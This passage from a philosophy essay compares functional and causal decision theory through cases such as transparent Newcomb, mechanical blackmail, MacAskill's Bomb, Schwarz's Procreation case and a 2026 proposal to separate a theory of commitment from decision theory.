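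MacAskill answers that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. If he didn't know what was in the closed box, he would hope that his child followed a rule that took one. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she took both. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about measuring success. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and found its claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals unclear. In the transparent game, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, either theory can come out ahead:

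| Players compared | FDT agents | Causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the predictor studies | $990,010 on average | $11,000 on average |
| Those who see a full large box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both rows are correct. Ninety-nine in a hundred FDT agents see a full box, compared with one in a hundred causal agents. Yudkowsky and Soares think the top row matters because an agent inclined to take both boxes will almost never find a full one. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should tell people what to do in the situation they are in, however they got there, which favors the bottom row. He admits he can't prove this is the better test.

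Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would have to consider which situations it would get into. But the engineer could change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. A causal agent who hates giving in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. In the mechanical blackmail case, her aversion would have to outweigh $999,000. She would not need to precommit, because she would most want to refuse when the letter arrived. A prisoner who cares about her twin as much as about herself will also cooperate. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. His causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

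This weakens the argument from utility by showing that FDT isn't the only way to build an agent who resists blackmail. It doesn't settle what a purely selfish agent should do.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rational". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve it for ways of deciding that the best theory endorses, and they object that a causal agent would replace her own way of deciding as soon as she could. Burgess applies the word to each act separately. Even if both sides agreed on which commitment to make, what the predictor will do and how much each kind of agent will earn, they would still give opposite advice to someone who sees two full boxes and has made no commitment, whichever definition of "rational" they adopted.

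### The earlier self as another person

If the agent and her earlier self are in effect two people, it is less obvious why she should be guided by what her earlier self wanted. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that what a person ought to do depends only on her state of mind at the time. On this view, known as *time-slice rationality*, her options are the decisions she can make at that moment. It would be wonderful if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but nobody ought to bring this about now, because nobody has that option. A sequence of acts isn't an option either, so Hedden rejects money-pump arguments, since nobody ever chooses the whole series of trades that loses the money.

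DiGiovanni applies this view to the transparent game by treating the player before the game and the player in front of the full box as two decision-makers, since they have nearly the same values but different evidence. The earlier player should bind the later one if she can. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later player, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

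One might object that people often carry out their intentions. DiGiovanni replies that in most such cases, either nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or something still supports it when they act. Someone who has found the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn around, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. It is harder to imagine a player feeling worse about taking an extra $1,000 that she can see.

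Another objection is that the later player also wants the million. DiGiovanni answers that she does, but she can already see whether the million is there, and nothing she decides will make that more likely. If the box is empty, she should blame her earlier self for failing to bind her. A defender of FDT might say that she is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. But only someone who doesn't know what the box contains would expect that policy to make the most money, and she can see what it contains.

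DiGiovanni answers Carlsmith's question with a comparison. Suppose the traveler's mother, who cares about her daughter's survival as much as her daughter does, meets the traveler and the driver in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since her daughter is already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the traveler, once in the city, has no more reason to pay than her mother does.

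The comparison leaves out the driver's prediction of what the traveler would do. Suppose the driver had rescued the traveler only because he foresaw that her mother would burn the money. An FDT agent in the mother's place would then burn it, even though she and her daughter are different people. Treating the traveler's earlier and later selves as separate people therefore doesn't refute FDT, whose followers also cooperate with twins. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggests that a time-slice version of FDT could take one box when the box is closed and both when it is open. The deeper disagreement is about whether an agent may disregard what she can see when she chooses.

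### Bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill challenges the conclusion directly with a case called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and planned to put a bomb in Left only if the prediction was that she would take Right. A note from the predictor says that she was predicted to take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

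Under FDT, she should take Left. Suppose, for illustration, that she values avoiding such a death at $1 billion. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left costs on average $1 billion divided by a trillion trillion, which is far less than a cent, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left would be the better policy at any error rate below one in ten million. Many people accept risks of roughly that size for money or convenience. But this agent can already see that the bomb is in Left, and she can still avoid it by paying $100.

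MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy what he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the one with the best result. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. He considers this violation worse than any of the odd verdicts that causal or evidential theorists have to accept.

Demski replies that we can't judge a theory by its results in a case without knowing how agents come to face that case. Nearly every agent who would take Left finds no bomb there and saves $100. Demski thinks that faulting the choice because a rare agent does find a bomb is like calling a sensible bet foolish because it lost. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right, with no predictor, FDT would also favor taking Right.

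The comparison with a bet is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't avoid the loss. The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet handed over the money, and could walk away without anyone minding. She faces the same question as the traveler in the city, whether to accept a loss she can still avoid, but she would lose her life instead of $1,000.

The case also needs more detail about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she could follow the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor would then expect her to take Left. An agent with this policy who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake, and even under FDT she takes Right and lives.

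If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real one can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real and her choice won't hurt her if she is simulated. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another replies that even this selfish person would have bound herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first answers that since she didn't, it is rational for her to take Right, so their disagreement is again about premise 3.

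Schwarz makes the same objection with a more ordinary case. Someone will be ruined unless she pays a blackmailer $1, and she is certain she will never face such a situation again. Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse on the ground that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. She is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer choose to avoid it.

One reader answers that the person with the letter may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whom the blackmailer considers when predicting what she would do. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he decides could make him hypothetical. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

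Some of the dispute over Bomb is verbal. When Demski says that FDT gets the most utility, he is judging by the probabilities that held before the prediction, whereas MacAskill is asking what will happen to the agent now. Even with this clarified, they disagree about which box the agent should take.

### Which earlier self, with which beliefs?

Premise 1 doesn't specify how far back "beforehand" goes, and an agent may want different commitments at different times. In counterfactual mugging, before the coin lands she would bind herself to pay, but she would not do so after learning that it landed tails. UDT and cohesive decision theory deal with this by fixing a starting point from which she evaluates her plans.

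Some agents never had an earlier self who didn't know the outcome. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. A person who has never calculated the digit could once have bet on it, but a program that had it in memory from the start never could. A theorist who thinks the program should pay must therefore appeal to a commitment that no actual self would have made. DiGiovanni objects to this use of the argument. He agrees that someone may benefit from convincing herself that updateless choice is rational before she faces a predictor, but this requires an earlier self who could benefit.

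Schwarz's *Procreation* case goes back even further, to a choice made before the agent was born. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60 and never existing at 0. If p is the probability that his father would have remained childless had FDT recommended it, remaining childless is worth 100 × (1 − p) to him under FDT. This is less than 60 if p is above 40%, so FDT then recommends having children, although he already exists and would be happier without them.

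Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than causal agents in this case. The comparison is uneven because a causal agent does better only if his father had children anyway. If every man's father had the same preferences and used the same rule as his son, few causal agents would be born. But this defense of FDT counts never existing as a loss that a rule should help an agent avoid, and nobody can precommit before he exists.

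Premise 1 also does not specify which beliefs the earlier self should use. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found she preferred hummus. He says that she should choose avocado if her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs. Demski answers that she should use those beliefs to evaluate policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was always a better policy than "choose avocado". An updateless agent can respond to evidence as long as her policy includes the response.

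Researchers who have tried to develop updateless theories still see a trade-off between learning from information and keeping the advantages of commitment. The game of chicken illustrates it. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If she waits to see what the other driver does and then responds optimally, anyone who knows this can commit to going straight and make her swerve. Suppose she thinks the other driver is 90% likely to swerve if she commits first. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better than the −1 she gets if she waits and has to swerve. But if both drivers start with this belief, both commit and they crash. Each also has a reason to commit before thinking any further, since she might discover that the other has already committed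 and then swerve.

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she responds to what she learns as her past self would have wanted. Information can harm her only if someone penalizes her specifically for having it.

The critics accept that her policy can use information, but they worry that she must decide in advance which information to use and how, and that she may decide badly because she knows so little at that point. In mechanical blackmail, for example, a policy of refusing is better if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than 0.1% of refusers. Suppose the agent first estimates the rate at 0.01% and later gets evidence that it is 5%. At 5%, refusing costs $50,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she would do well to have a policy of paying if she gets such evidence. But a careful blackmailer could then profit by pretending to be careless.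 So she also needs a policy about when to trust the evidence, and she has to choose it before she knows what tricks blackmailers use.

Yudkowsky's answer works for problems like Newcomb's, where the agent knows every possible observation and its probability. It is less helpful when her early beliefs omit something important, because the commitment she would have made is only as good as those beliefs. This disagreement affects how much an agent should decide before learning about the others she will deal with.

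### Calling it a theory of commitment

MacAskill suggests that we can keep much of FDT's appeal without accepting its verdicts about acts. Under *global causal decision theory*, we judge acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. He points out that these judgments are consistent, because one is about an act and the other is about a disposition.

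A proposal from 2026 keeps more of FDT's behavior but separates it from decision theory. An agent makes a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory remains the study of which choices are rational, and a separate *commitment theory* covers what the general commitment requires, including acts that will be irrational when the time comes. An agent who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and, in Bomb, takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

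Burgess could accept much of this, since he also thinks people should commit themselves before a prediction is made. Schwarz could still call it insane to take Left while agreeing that someone might have wanted to bind herself to it. If agents have made the commitment and can't undo it, disagreement over whether their later acts are rational is largely about how to use the word "rational".

Whether people can make such a commitment is an empirical question. The proposal compares it to resolving to get up early, which sometimes works. But the agent in Bomb has to walk into a fire, whereas someone who stays in bed can try again the next day. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions bind them. Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind because she wrongly thinks she is committed may give up the money without gaining anything from the commitment.

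The two theories also differ on what an agent should do if it has had no chance to commit. Suppose a blackmailer studies the code of a new AI system and sends it a threat the moment someone switches it on. Under FDT, the system should refuse to pay. Under commitment theory, it has no past commitment to honor, so it will pay if it reasons causally.
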